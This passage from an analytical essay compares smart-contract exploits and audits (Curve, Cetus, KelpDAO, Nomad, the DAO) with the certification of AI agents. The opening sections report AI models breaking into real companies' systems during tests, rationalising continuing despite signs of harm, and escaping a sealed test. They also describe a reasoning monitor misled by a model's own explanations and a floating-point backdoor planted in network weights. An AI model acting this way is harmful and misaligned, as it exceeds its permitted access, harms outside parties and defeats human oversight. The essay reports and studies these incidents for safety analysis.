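| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

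In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On that view, Claude resembled the Uniswap contract, which was sound in the environment its developers had assumed. In September Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis, saying the diagnosis had relied too much on what Claude claimed to believe. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and partly to recklessness.

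The experiments behind this change are fairly convincing. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier history. The copies were much more likely than the original to take these results as signs of a real system. Anthropic also edited the record of the run to make it more obvious that the internet was real, then restarted the model from points in the middle. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a similar test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

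The misconfiguration therefore explains how Claude reached real systems, but only part of why it attacked them. Unlike the Uniswap contract, which could not detect that a token broke its developers' assumptions, an agent can notice that something is wrong and stop. The research model did so, though when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. A developer who can't change an agent after release would need good evidence that it stops reliably. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not provided this evidence, because none had combined mixed signs about whether the systems were real with a task that had no permitted solution.

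Anthropic searched 481 million records and found no other incident as severe. It also says that the tests ran without its products' safeguards, and that some of these would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July, in which its models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test and enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

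### Agents that act on each other's output

The PyPI incident also involved a failure between two automated systems. Fifteen real systems installed Claude's package in the hour or so it was available. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Claude's code ran on it and sent back passwords or similar credentials, which Claude used to enter the company's database. Claude took the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise. Installing packages automatically is a reasonable way to look for malware, but it became dangerous when the package came from an agent that was ready to use whatever its code sent back.

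A second AI system may fail to catch the errors of the first for a similar reason. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have detected the three main incidents. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated explanations led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real and so nobody could be harmed. The monitor relied on an account written by the model it was supposed to check. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

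Harm can also arise when both agents follow their rules. Suppose a household has one agent that summarises the post and another that pays bills. The summarising agent has no access to money, and the paying agent pays only bills that appear in the summaries. Separate tests might show that the summaries are accurate and that the payments always match them. A fraudster could still post a false invoice, which the first agent would summarise correctly and the second would pay. To prevent this, the developers need a rule that covers both agents together, for example that somebody must confirm a debt before either agent treats it as genuine.

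Checking agents together is hard for the same reason as checking transactions together, because the number of possible orderings grows very quickly. If two agents take ten actions each, there are 184,756 ways to interleave them, and with three agents there are more than five trillion. Babel and colleagues could start from a known list of transactions, but agents write new messages as they run, so their developers have no complete list to put in order.

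The shortcut Bartoletti and colleagues found for contracts doesn't help much either. One of its main conditions is that an attacker can't influence what the new contract observes. An agent that reads email or web pages fails this condition because strangers can write what it reads. A developer could restrict a fixed agent to a short list of tools and correspondents and test those combinations before release. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can connect a copy to other tools and other agents, just as anyone could open a Uniswap pool for a token that Uniswap's developers never intended to support.

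## What a proof takes for granted

Even a contract that never interacts with an unexpected token or caller depends on its trusted base, meaning the compiler, the computers, the cryptography and anything else its proof assumes to work. A fault in any of these can cause a loss even if the proof is correct and covers the right property.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives an example from outside finance. In 2026 the author tested a version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, that came with proofs in Lean. The method was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs, and it exposed two bugs. One let an attacker stall or crash the program, and nothing in the specification ruled that out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which compiled Lean programs run, which could write past the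 end of a block of memory. The proofs were valid, but they assumed that the runtime was correct.

Developers can choose what to trust and disclose their choice. A talk on the website of Lean (2026) describes SampCert, which generates random noise for published statistics so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof, and Amazon uses it in a data-sharing service. Amazon runs a version produced by a special converter instead of Lean's compiler, so a bug in the compiler can't affect that version, but a bug in the converter could. Developers always have to trust something, because the program that checks the proof has to run on some computer.

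### The Vyper compiler and Curve

Curve, a token exchange, wrote its contracts in a language called Vyper. On 30 July 2023, several attackers took an estimated $70 million from projects that used Curve's pools, according to *Explained* (Behnke, 2023). Friendly hackers rescued some of the money, which reduced the loss to about $52 million. The source code contained the right protection against reentrancy, but the compiler turned it into faulty bytecode, according to *#4* (BlockSec, 2024).

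The protection is a lock. A developer marks certain functions with the name of a lock, and the compiler adds a flag. A marked function refuses to start if its flag is up. Otherwise it raises the flag, does its work and lowers the flag again. Functions that name the same lock should share one flag, so that nobody can enter one of them while another is unfinished. Three versions of the compiler gave every function its own flag:

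| Step | One shared flag, as the source code required | Separate flags, as the compiler produced |
|---|---|---|
| Thief calls function A | The flag goes up | A's flag goes up |
| A sends ether before it updates its records, which starts the thief's code | The flag is still up | A's flag is still up |
| Thief's code calls function B | B refuses to start | B's flag is down, so B runs with outdated records |

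The faulty lock still blocked a second call to the same function, so a simple test of it would have passed. Vyper's own tests did not include a call from one locked function into another.

In its post-mortem, the Vyper team traces the mistake to an earlier repair. Version 0.2.14 could store a lock's flag in the same place as other data. In the code of the investment service Yearn, one flag shared its location with the management fee. A user reported failing tests, and the team withdrew the version. Version 0.2.15, released in July 2021, moved the flags somewhere safe but dropped the check for whether a lock already had a flag.

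The team fixed this four months later, in version 0.3.1, without realising what it meant for contracts already in use. The developer who made the first part of the fix described it as an optimisation, because the compiler was reserving storage it didn't need. The team also added the missing test but did not warn the owners of existing contracts, which remained exposed for another 20 months.

Etherscan's "Verified" label could not have revealed the problem, because recompiling the source code with the same compiler version produces the same faulty bytecode. A proof about the source code would have missed the fault too. A proof about the bytecode doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, which is a good reason to prefer one, but it still relies on other assumptions. For example, it would have missed this theft under the Certora Prover's usual assumption that outside contracts don't call back.

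Proving the Vyper compiler correct would require an exact definition of the language, which Vyper's developers said in 2023 they had yet to write. They also decided to pay for reports of bugs in every past version of the compiler, because an immutable contract keeps any faults introduced by the version that compiled it.

### An overflow check at Cetus

Contracts also rely on libraries, collections of ready-made functions. Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, blamed an open-source library for the theft it suffered on 22 May 2025. BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026) estimates the loss at $223 million. Jain's *Cetus DEX releases post-mortem, outlines recovery plan following $223M exploit* reports that Sui's operators froze about $162 million of it.

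The faulty function multiplied a number by 2^64, in a format that holds at most 256 binary digits. If the result doesn't fit, the leading digits disappear. A calculator with room for six decimal digits has the same problem when it multiplies by 100. The answer to 10,003 × 100 is 1,000,300, which has seven digits, so the calculator drops the 1 at the front and shows 300. The library had a check to prevent this, but with the wrong limit:

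| | Six-digit calculator | Cetus's library |
|---|---|---|
| Room for | 6 decimal digits | 256 binary digits |
| Multiplies by | 100 | 2^64 |
| Should refuse any number from | 10,000 | 2^192 |
| Refuses only numbers above | 990,000 | 2^256 − 2^192 |

Cetus used the function to calculate how many tokens a depositor had to pay for a share of a pool. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) reconstructs the calculation. The thief asked for a share of about 10^34 units, which brought the number to just over 2^192. The check failed to reject it, the leading digits were lost, and the contract charged a single unit of the token for the whole share. The thief then exchanged the share for tokens in the pool.

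In early 2023 the firm OtterSec reviewed a version of Cetus for another blockchain, Aptos, and pointed out that the multiplication had no check. The developers added one on OtterSec's recommendation, but when they moved the code to Sui a couple of months later, they gave the check the wrong limit. OtterSec and a second firm, MoveBit, reviewed the Sui code without finding the error, and a third, Zellic, found nothing serious in April 2025. Dedaub, which sells audits itself, suggests that the library containing the error may have been out of scope, as Balancer's mathematics library was in one review of Balancer.

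Sui's programming language may have added to the false confidence. It stops a program when addition or ordinary multiplication overflows, but not when the overflow comes from multiplying by shifting digits to the left, as this function did.

A library belongs to the trusted base if the proof doesn't cover its code. If a user replaces the function with a summary such as "returns n × 2^64 or reports an overflow", the proof assumes that the library is right. If the user has the prover check that summary against the real code, the trusted base gets smaller. The check would probably have been easy, since solvers handle multiplication by a fixed number well, and it would have exposed the wrong limit. Sharing a library also spreads its mistakes. Verichains' *Multiple Sui Projects Previously Exposed to Critical Math Bug* found that three other projects, Kriya, Flow X and Turbo Finance, had had the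 same flaw. All three had already upgraded their contracts.

### One signer at KelpDAO

Some contracts act on instructions that only an outside party can confirm. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether deposited with validators. A contract on Ethereum held the original tokens so that people could use rsETH on other blockchains, and released them when it received a message that their owner had sent them back. The contract couldn't read the other blockchains, so it relied on an outside service to sign each genuine message.

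KelpDAO's settings required a signature from only one service. On 18 April 2026 an attacker who had compromised that service forged a message, and the contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) points out that the contract did what its designers intended. A proof that it releases tokens only after a correctly signed message would have been true even during the theft.

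KelpDAO had paid for audits, but the auditors were hired to read the code, and the number of signers was a setting outside the code. Runtime Verification recommends building a formal model that lists everyone a system trusts, and using it to work out what happens if each turns hostile. For KelpDAO, such a model would have shown that one compromised signer could release everything the contract held, then $1.07 billion. It would also have shown that lending services accepted rsETH as collateral, so a thief could quickly borrow other assets against stolen tokens.

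Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, overstates the case for a full model here. Just asking how many signatures the contract needed would have revealed the same weakness. A model is more useful in a system with dozens of such dependencies, where people forget to ask about some of them.

More signers would have helped if an attacker had to compromise each one separately. If each signer independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, requiring two signatures cuts the risk to 0.01%. But the chances are rarely independent. Drift, another financial service, did require several people to sign, but earlier that month thieves had taken $285 million from it after spending weeks deceiving those people.

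An AI agent that takes orders from whoever holds its owner's key has the same weakness. A proof that it never disobeys its owner would not help if the key were stolen, because the agent would then obey the thief.

### The BN254 warning

Tornado Cash is a group of immutable contracts that people use to hide where their ether came from. A user deposits a fixed amount and keeps a secret note. To withdraw the money to a new address, the user sends a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data showing that the sender knows the note for some unspent deposit without revealing which deposit. This proof is part of the payment and has nothing to do with formal verification. The contract checks it with calculations on an elliptic curve called BN254. Certain problems about this curve should be too hard for any computer to solve. Anyone who could solve them could forge a proof and withdraw money they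 never deposited.

On 6 December 2026, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso, two researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure", even against ordinary computers. They advised Tornado Cash users to withdraw calmly over the coming weeks (CoinLab, *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit*, 2026). The Foundation also said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe (Abrams, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, 2026).

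Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time, according to White, and two other privacy services that use the curve, Railgun and Privacy Pools, held about $87 million and $9 million. CoinLab cites a lower figure from The Block for Tornado Cash, $444 million, which counts 306,483 ether in four pools. Users withdrew about 5,150 ether, or 1.7% of the ether in those pools, in the first three hours. Nobody can change Tornado Cash, though some other applications can switch to different cryptography by a vote.

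The researchers did not reveal what the weakness is or what an attack would cost. Drake wrote separately that there was a "material chance" that someone could empty Tornado Cash with one forged proof, for far less money than it holds. He advised people to assume that well-funded attackers could already do it. Neither White nor CoinLab reports that an attack has happened or that anyone disputes that one is practical. Outsiders cannot test the claim because no method has been published. Users still have good reason to withdraw, since withdrawing costs little and they could otherwise lose everything they deposited.

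Cryptographers already knew that the curve was weaker than its users had once believed. *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, says that many libraries adopted BN254 for 128-bit security, meaning that an attack should take about 2^128 steps. Better attacks had reduced this to at most 2^100, about 270 million times fewer. An attack was still impractical, because a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. The December warning implies that an attack may now take much less computation.

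A bug in software that uses the curve is much easier to fix than a weakness in the curve itself. *CVE-2025-30147* (Sanso, 2025) describes a fault in Besu, one of the programs that Ethereum's computers use to run contracts. One version of Besu handled BN254 operations incorrectly, which could have made its results differ from those of the rest of the network. Besu's developers corrected this in release 25.3.0, and operators only had to install it, but no new release of Besu can make the curve harder to attack.

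### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most proofs about neural networks treat the network's calculations as exact, but real networks usually run in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. A machine that keeps three significant digits, for example, calculates 1,000 + 1 as 1,000.

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates this with sums like the ones below. Single precision keeps about 7 decimal digits, and double precision about 16.

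| Sum, from left to right | Exact result | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A graphics processor splits long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input, even on one machine.

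Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit these small differences. They trained networks to label handwritten digits and small photographs, and used the checker MIPVerify to prove that slight changes to an image would not change its label. They darkened an image until it only just passed MIPVerify's check. Darkening it by another ten-millionth of its original brightness would have made it fail.

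They then had the checker find the permitted variation of the image that came closest to getting a different label, and randomly altered its pixels by up to two ten-millionths at a time. They tried this with five ways of doing the arithmetic in PyTorch, a standard program for running networks, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics chips. With each, they found images that the network mislabelled, although MIPVerify had ruled out any.

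An ordinary user would almost never encounter an image so close to the limit. A checker can also protect against this attack by requiring a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error, and some checkers did so in 2020 for simple ways of doing the arithmetic. Jia and Rinard warned that informal adjustments would not be enough. MIPVerify uses a solver that also rounds its numbers, so its results can be wrong even for the exact network.

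Szász and colleagues found a more serious problem, which checking the exact network more carefully cannot solve. A network can contain a sum that comes to 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 on a particular machine. Whoever writes the weights can use this sum as a switch that keeps the network harmless in exact arithmetic but changes its behaviour on the customer's machine. The change can be as large as the attacker likes, such as swapping the two labels of a two-class classifier. Szász and colleagues built networks with such switches, and every checker in the study gave wrong results for them.

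This result weakens the protection that proofs offer against dishonest trainers. A bank could buy a loan-approval network with a backdoor from another company and still hold a valid certificate for it, because the certificate would correctly describe the exact function, which the bank never runs.

To rule out such switches, a checker has to cover every order in which the machine might add the numbers. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a neuron may add thousands. The task is much easier if the developer makes the machine always use the same order and precision, because the checker can then follow the same steps and allow for rounding at each one.

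Both papers also mention whole-number arithmetic as an option. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as every value fits in the available bits, but Cetus's library shows that the check for this must be correct.

Rounding is less of a risk in an honestly trained network, since nobody has planted a switch in it. But it can still matter when a language model gives two possible next words almost equal scores. A tiny difference can then decide which word the model picks, and this affects everything it writes afterwards, which for an agent may include the name of the person to pay.

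### What an agent's certificate would assume

A certificate for an agent would cover one particular combination of weights, instructions, software and machines. If any of these changes after release, the certificate may no longer apply, even though the developer hasn't touched the agent:

| The certificate assumes the same | What could change | Whether the owner could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Somebody retrains the model, or compresses it to fit a smaller machine | Yes, by comparing a fingerprint of the file with the certified one |
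| Instructions | Whoever runs a copy adds a sentence | Yes, in the same way |
| Number format and order of arithmetic | An update to the software that runs the network adds numbers in a different order | Only if the certificate names the exact software and settings |
| Tools | A company changes what its web service does or returns | Often not, because the service runs on the company's own computers |
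| Hardware | The owner moves the agent to a different type of chip | Yes, but not what effect the move will have |
| Key holder | A thief steals the owner's key | Not from the signatures, because the thief's are valid too |

Cryptographic fingerprints make the weights and instructions fairly easy to check, as long as the cryptography stays sound. Tools are harder to check, because fingerprints of the weights don't cover them. A fingerprint of Claude's weights would have matched throughout the tests that Anthropic wrongly believed were sealed off from the internet.

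A certificate could name all these conditions, and the agent's software could be written to start only if they hold. This would make the agent safer but might shorten its life, because manufacturers eventually stop making any given chip. An owner whose last working chip fails would have to give up either the agent or the certificate.

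## How often audited contracts fail

Balancer, Cetus and KelpDAO had all paid for audits before thieves robbed them. We cannot use these cases to estimate how often audited contracts fail, because they are famous for the amount of money stolen, and contracts that work don't get post-mortems.

A count of victims isn't enough either. Hacken's *Q1 2026 Security Report* (2026) lists six audited projects that attackers exploited in the first quarter of 2026. Whether six is a lot depends on how many audited projects there were and how the unaudited ones fared. Here is an example with invented numbers:

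| | Audited | Unaudited |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 900 | 100 |
| Share that thieves rob | 3% | 15% |
| Victims | 27 | 15 |

In this example, an unaudited project is five times as likely as an audited one to lose its money. Audited projects make up 27 of the 42 victims, or 64%, only because they make up 90% of all projects.

### Why published shares conflict

Estimates of the share of attacked projects that had been audited range from about 20% to 92%. One of the lower figures comes from an academic paper, *DeFi Auditing*, by Feng, Hitsch and colleagues, who checked whether projects attacked between April 2018 and April 2022 had been audited beforehand. (DeFi, or decentralised finance, means financial services run by smart contracts.) Across 181 attacks, they counted 189 exploited vulnerabilities, 140 in unaudited projects and 43 in audited ones. They do not explain the other six.

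The remaining estimates come from companies that sell security services. Halborn, which sells audits, puts the audited share at 20% for the hundred largest thefts from 2014 to 2024 (*Top 100 DeFi Hacks 2025*, 2025). Tong, whose employer Zellic also sells audits, counts 15 of the 20 largest thefts on a public list as unaudited (*You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack*). Fang runs AnChain.AI, which sells a service that monitors contracts after release, and puts the audited share for 2022 at 91.96% (*Smart Contract Audits Have Failed*, 2023).

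| Source | What it counts | Audited share |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 189 exploited vulnerabilities, 2018–2022 | 23% |
| Halborn | 100 largest thefts, 2014–2024 | 20% of victims, 10.8% of the money |
| Tong | 20 largest thefts | 25% |
| Fang | Major incidents of 2022 | 92% |

Fang applies the same percentage to the money lost in one passage and to the number of contracts in another. It is unlikely to be right for both, because a few thefts account for most of the money. The Block's *Crypto hacks average $25 million as largest exploits skew industry losses* (2026) reports that five thefts made up 62% of the funds stolen in 2024 and 2025. According to Hacken's *H1 2025 Security Report* (2025), flaws in contracts led to losses of $263 million in the first half of 2025, including $223 million from Cetus. Three firms had reviewed Cetus's code. This one audited project alone therefore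 accounts for about 85% of the money lost, but it would be only one case in a count of thefts.

The shares also depend on whether the count includes stolen keys, a threat that Halborn's *Breaking Down the Top 50 DeFi Hacks* acknowledges a contract audit cannot detect. Hacken attributed about 59% of all losses in the first half of 2025 to access control failures, which include stolen keys. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* puts the 2025 share for key thefts and other infrastructure failures at only 10.3%. Both figures could be right, because only Hacken counts exchanges run by ordinary companies. One such exchange, Bybit, lost nearly $1.5 billion that year. Hacken's *2025 Security Report* (2025) attributes $512 million of the year's roughly $4 billion in losses to errors in contract code, which is 13% of the total, or about 20% without Bybit.

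If a project with audited code loses its money through a stolen key, a researcher could reasonably count it as audited or leave it out. An earlier edition of Halborn's *Top 100 DeFi Hacks* describes 20% of the victims as audited and 39% as not audited, so Halborn seems to have put the other 41% in a separate group. For the 50 largest thefts up to 2022, Halborn reported that 34% hit unaudited contracts and 38% fell outside the scope of an audit. The unaudited share is therefore 34% or 72%, depending on whether the 38% count as unaudited.

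### Nomad's change after an audit

Code added after an audit causes a similar problem. Nomad ran a bridge. Like KelpDAO's, this contract held tokens for use on other blockchains and released them when it received a genuine message. The audit firm Quantstamp reviewed the code in June 2022.

On 21 June, Nomad updated the contract. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), later investigated. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, the new code interacted with a value already stored in the contract's initial settings. From then on, the contract carried out any message it had not processed before, genuine or not.

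Attackers first used the flaw on 1 August. Once the method became known, others sent hundreds of nearly identical transactions. In *The Nomad Bridge Hack*, Behnke (2022) reports that the bridge's holdings fell from $190.74 million to $1,794 within hours. According to the FTC, attackers took about $186 million, of which Nomad recovered about $37.5 million.

Tong counts Nomad as unaudited, even though an audit report exists, because according to Quantstamp the faulty code arrived after the audit had begun. Tong compared the file containing the flaw with the version Quantstamp had reviewed and found that the audit covered only 18.6% of the code in use.

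According to the FTC, Nomad made the change in response to a security audit. Rekt's *Nomad Bridge* points out that Quantstamp had warned of a similar vulnerability in its audit report and complained that Nomad's team had misunderstood the issue. An audit of the final code might also have missed the flaw. CertiK's *Nomad Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* argues that a conventional audit would have had difficulty finding it, because auditors usually assume that the settings are correct. A simple test might have found it. The FTC alleges that Nomad mostly tested whether the contract accepted valid messages, and did not test whether it also accepted certain invalid ones.

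A developer who retrains an AI agent to fix a problem found in a safety test would similarly have to repeat all the other tests on the new weights.

### Comparing audited and unaudited projects

To find out whether audits reduce thefts, researchers need data on projects that were not robbed as well as those that were. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 4,108 projects launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% had an audit before launch, and about 4% suffered an attack within six months.

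With a figure for how common audits are, the shares of victims can be turned into relative risks:

risk if audited / risk if unaudited = (audited victims / unaudited victims) × (unaudited projects / audited projects)

Halborn's 20% gives (20/80) × (54/46) = 0.29, so audited projects would face less than a third of the risk of unaudited ones. Fang's 92% implies they would face about 13 times the risk. Neither result is reliable, because Halborn and Fang did not draw their victims from the same 4,108 projects. The gap between the results does show that the share of victims that had been audited is weak evidence of how auditing affects risk.

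In Landsman and colleagues' data, audited projects were more likely to be attacked than unaudited ones. This doesn't mean that audits do harm. Developers are more likely to buy an audit if their project relies on oracles, runs on several blockchains or attracts a lot of money at launch, and these features may also attract thieves or give them more ways in.

Landsman and colleagues tried to remove this bias in two ways. They first matched audited projects with similar unaudited ones. The audited projects had about 16% higher odds of being attacked, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also used an August 2022 FBI warning that advised investors to check whether a project had an audit. After the warning, audits became more common among projects whose token holders vote on decisions, relative to other projects. If audits prevented many attacks, this extra auditing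 should have reduced them, but the study found no significant effect.

Audits could still be useful. Only about 200 projects in the data suffered an attack, so a moderate benefit would be hard to detect. Some attacks targeted infrastructure, and a review of contract code cannot prevent those. The category "any audit" also ranges from a hurried check to months of work by specialists.

Landsman and colleagues found no significant difference between leading auditors and others using one statistical correction, but two other methods showed fewer attacks and smaller losses for leading auditors' clients. They define leading auditors as the three firms with the largest market share at the time, which measures popularity more than skill. CertiK and PeckShield, which were in this group for part of the period, had both reviewed bZx's code without finding the self-transfer bug.

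One of the favourable results relies on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues argue that ChatGPT made it cheaper for teams to check their own code, especially those already using GitHub, a website for sharing software. These teams became less likely to hire a leading auditor, and the researchers link that change to more attacks. The inference holds only if ChatGPT affected attacks in no other way. It may also have helped thieves study the teams' public code, which would make the auditors look more useful than they were. Or it may have helped the teams find their own bugs, making the auditors look less useful.

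Landsman and colleagues also studied bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting bugs and usually start after launch. They estimate that such a programme reduces the probability of an attack over the following six months by 0.279, or about 28 percentage points. That estimate is implausibly large, because only about 4% of projects suffered an attack in their first six months. Some benefit is plausible, since MakerDAO learned of its critical bug through a bounty.

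The abstract of *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* (Lyandres, 2024), another version of the study, also reports no significant link between having an audit at launch and later attacks or losses. It says that leading auditors help sustain trust and resilience, but does not claim that they reduce attacks.

### What auditors and tools miss

Feng and colleagues read the audit reports for the 43 audited cases. In 25 cases the report did not mention the vulnerability that the thief later used. In 11 the auditors had looked for that type of vulnerability and missed it. The other seven reports did mention it. Of those seven projects, two had fixed the problem, one had partly fixed it, three had done nothing, and the outcome for the last was unclear. Better follow-up could have helped in a few cases, but in most of the 43 the developers had received no warning.

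Automated tools also miss many serious bugs. *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, examined 516 serious bugs from 2021 and 2022. Of these, 462 came from contests in which outsiders review code for prizes before release, and 54 from reports on contracts already in use. The study excluded bugs that an ordinary user could not exploit and compared the remaining 385 with the kinds of bug that 37 published tools can detect. About 80% were of kinds that none of the tools could detect, both in the contests and in the contracts already in use.

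Most of the tools check for patterns that are suspicious in any contract, such as reentrancy, but many serious bugs are mistakes only because of what a particular contract is meant to do. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Redacted Cartel, a project whose token let owners authorise other people to spend a limited amount for them. Suppose Alice allowed Bob to spend 10 of her tokens, and Eve, who had no permission, asked the contract to move 0 tokens from Alice to Bob. The contract should have subtracted 0 from Eve's allowance, which was 0. Instead, it subtracted 0 from Bob's allowance of 10 and recorded the result as Eve's, which let her spend 10 of Alice's tokens.

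No balance changes when Eve makes this request, so checking the sum of balances would not reveal the error. To catch the error, a tool would need a rule such as "only the owner can increase an allowance". Several rounds of auditing, including checks with automated tools, missed the bug. An outside researcher later reported it and received $560,000.

The 80% figure may make the tools look worse than they are. If developers run them before a contest, the contestants see only the bugs that remain. Zhang and colleagues also based the figure mainly on the types of bug each tool is designed to detect.

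In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues ran security tools on contracts that attackers had exploited. They started with 75 tools and chose five that were freely available, needed no input from the user and covered different methods. They gave each tool an hour per contract.

| | Attacks | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks studied | 127 | $2,332 million |
| Attacks using a type of flaw that at least one tool looks for | 32 | $272 million |
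| Attacks that the tools could have prevented | 11 | $149 million |

All 11 involved reentrancy. The tools could have prevented about 6% of the losses, and only if developers had picked out the real warnings from many others. One tool, Solhint, reported one type of error in five of the contracts, and every report was false. This study and Feng and colleagues' study both started from 181 attacks, probably the same ones, so they are not fully independent evidence. The tools also date from 2023 or earlier. In a more recent test by Anthropic, AI models produced working exploits for 207 of 405 previously exploited contracts.

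Chaliasos and colleagues also surveyed 49 developers and auditors, most of whom worked with leading projects. Only about half of the auditors found security tools helpful, and 76% spent no more than a fifth of their audit time using them. Both groups considered errors in a contract's logic a major threat that the tools did not handle well.

Tools that need input from the user, such as Certora's prover, could prevent more attacks. Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that such tools might have prevented the 47 of 127 attacks that involved missing checks or faulty logic. That number is an upper limit, because someone would have had to supply the right property for each contract beforehand.

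### The missing figures for formally verified contracts

None of these studies compares loss rates for formally verified contracts with those for similar contracts without proofs. Feng and colleagues found that five of nine leading audit firms use formal verification as one step in an audit, so a contract with proofs may appear in the data only as audited. Fang lists Certora among six firms that carried out ten audits of Euler, a lending service that lost $196 million in 2023, but doesn't say whether any of the audits included a proof or what property was proved.

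The thefts from Balancer and Uniswap show that proofs can fail to prevent a theft, but not how often this happens or whether verified contracts are robbed less often than others.

Even with better records, a simple comparison of verified and unverified contracts could make formal verification look more or less effective than it is. Developers are more likely to pay for proofs if a contract will hold a lot of money, and such contracts attract more capable thieves. This would make verification look less effective. But teams that pay for proofs may also test more carefully and protect their keys better, and simple contracts are both easier to prove correct and less likely to contain mistakes. These differences would make verification look more effective. Researchers would also have to separate contracts with only one narrow proved property from those proved to meet a thorough specification.

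Small samples are a further obstacle to measuring whether proofs prevent thefts. Suppose thieves rob 4% of ordinary contracts and proofs cut this to 2%. Among 100 verified contracts, researchers would expect two thefts instead of four, but they would see two or fewer about 23% of the time even if proofs had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, they would need about 1,100 contracts in each group.

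A similar study of AI agents would be harder still. Thefts from contracts leave a trace on a public ledger, so researchers can often count them even if the developers say nothing. Evidence of harm by an agent may exist only in a company's private records. For example, Anthropic did not notice that Claude had broken into real companies' systems until it reviewed its own records.

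## After release: repairs, rescues and stronger attackers

When somebody finds a flaw in a contract that already holds money, its developers can act only if they kept some power over it. If they kept none, they have to ask the people who run the blockchain to overrule the code. Each of these powers has a price:

| Power | Use once somebody has found a flaw | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | Developers replace the faulty code | Anyone who steals the key can replace good code with bad |
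| Pause | Developers stop payments while they look for a solution | Anyone who steals the key can lock up everyone's money |
| Delay before payments | Users and developers have time to notice a theft and respond | Honest users have to wait too |
| Expiry date | The owner takes over the contract and frees any stuck money | Users have to trust the owner from that date |
| Intervention by the network | The blockchain's operators freeze or move money, whatever the code allows | Nobody can rely completely on the code |

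### Keys, delays and expiry dates

bZx could pause and repair its tokens after the self-transfer theft, but Balancer's power to pause its older pools had expired before the attack of 2025. The expiry meant that depositors didn't have to trust Balancer indefinitely. It also left Balancer unable to protect those pools from copycats.

A stolen pause key does less damage than a stolen upgrade key, because a thief can use the pause key to lock up money but not to take it. Developers can give the pause key to more people, so that somebody is awake when an attack starts. Sharing an upgrade key is riskier, and requiring several signatures doesn't remove the risk, because signers can be deceived, as they were at Drift.

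In June 2016 Buterin recommended waiting periods to guard against theft and expiry dates to guard against accidental loss. With an expiry date, money would be stuck for good only if the contract failed and its owner had also disappeared or turned dishonest. He also liked a proposal for MakerDAO to delay any change its voters approved, so that people who disliked the change could sell their tokens first. Such a delay limits what a thief can do with a stolen upgrade key. But it also slows honest repairs, and a thief who studies an announced repair may work out the flaw before it is fixed.

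### The DAO's 27 days

The DAO is the best-known case of a delay that worked. On 17 June 2016 a thief used reentrancy to withdraw the same share of the fund many times. WithSecure (2016) put the theft at 3.6 million ether, a third of the fund, then worth about $53 million. Five days earlier, one of the fund's creators had assured investors that this kind of bug did not put their money at risk.

The thief had misused a function that let investors leave and set up a new fund with their share, so the stolen ether ended up in one of these funds, called a child DAO. Its rules prevented anyone from withdrawing ether for about 27 days, as Buterin (2016) explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* on the day of the attack.

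According to Hacking Distributed (2016), friendly hackers used the time to take most of the remaining ether with the thief's method and move it to a child DAO they controlled. Rescuers can also exploit a flaw that nobody can patch, provided they act before another thief does.

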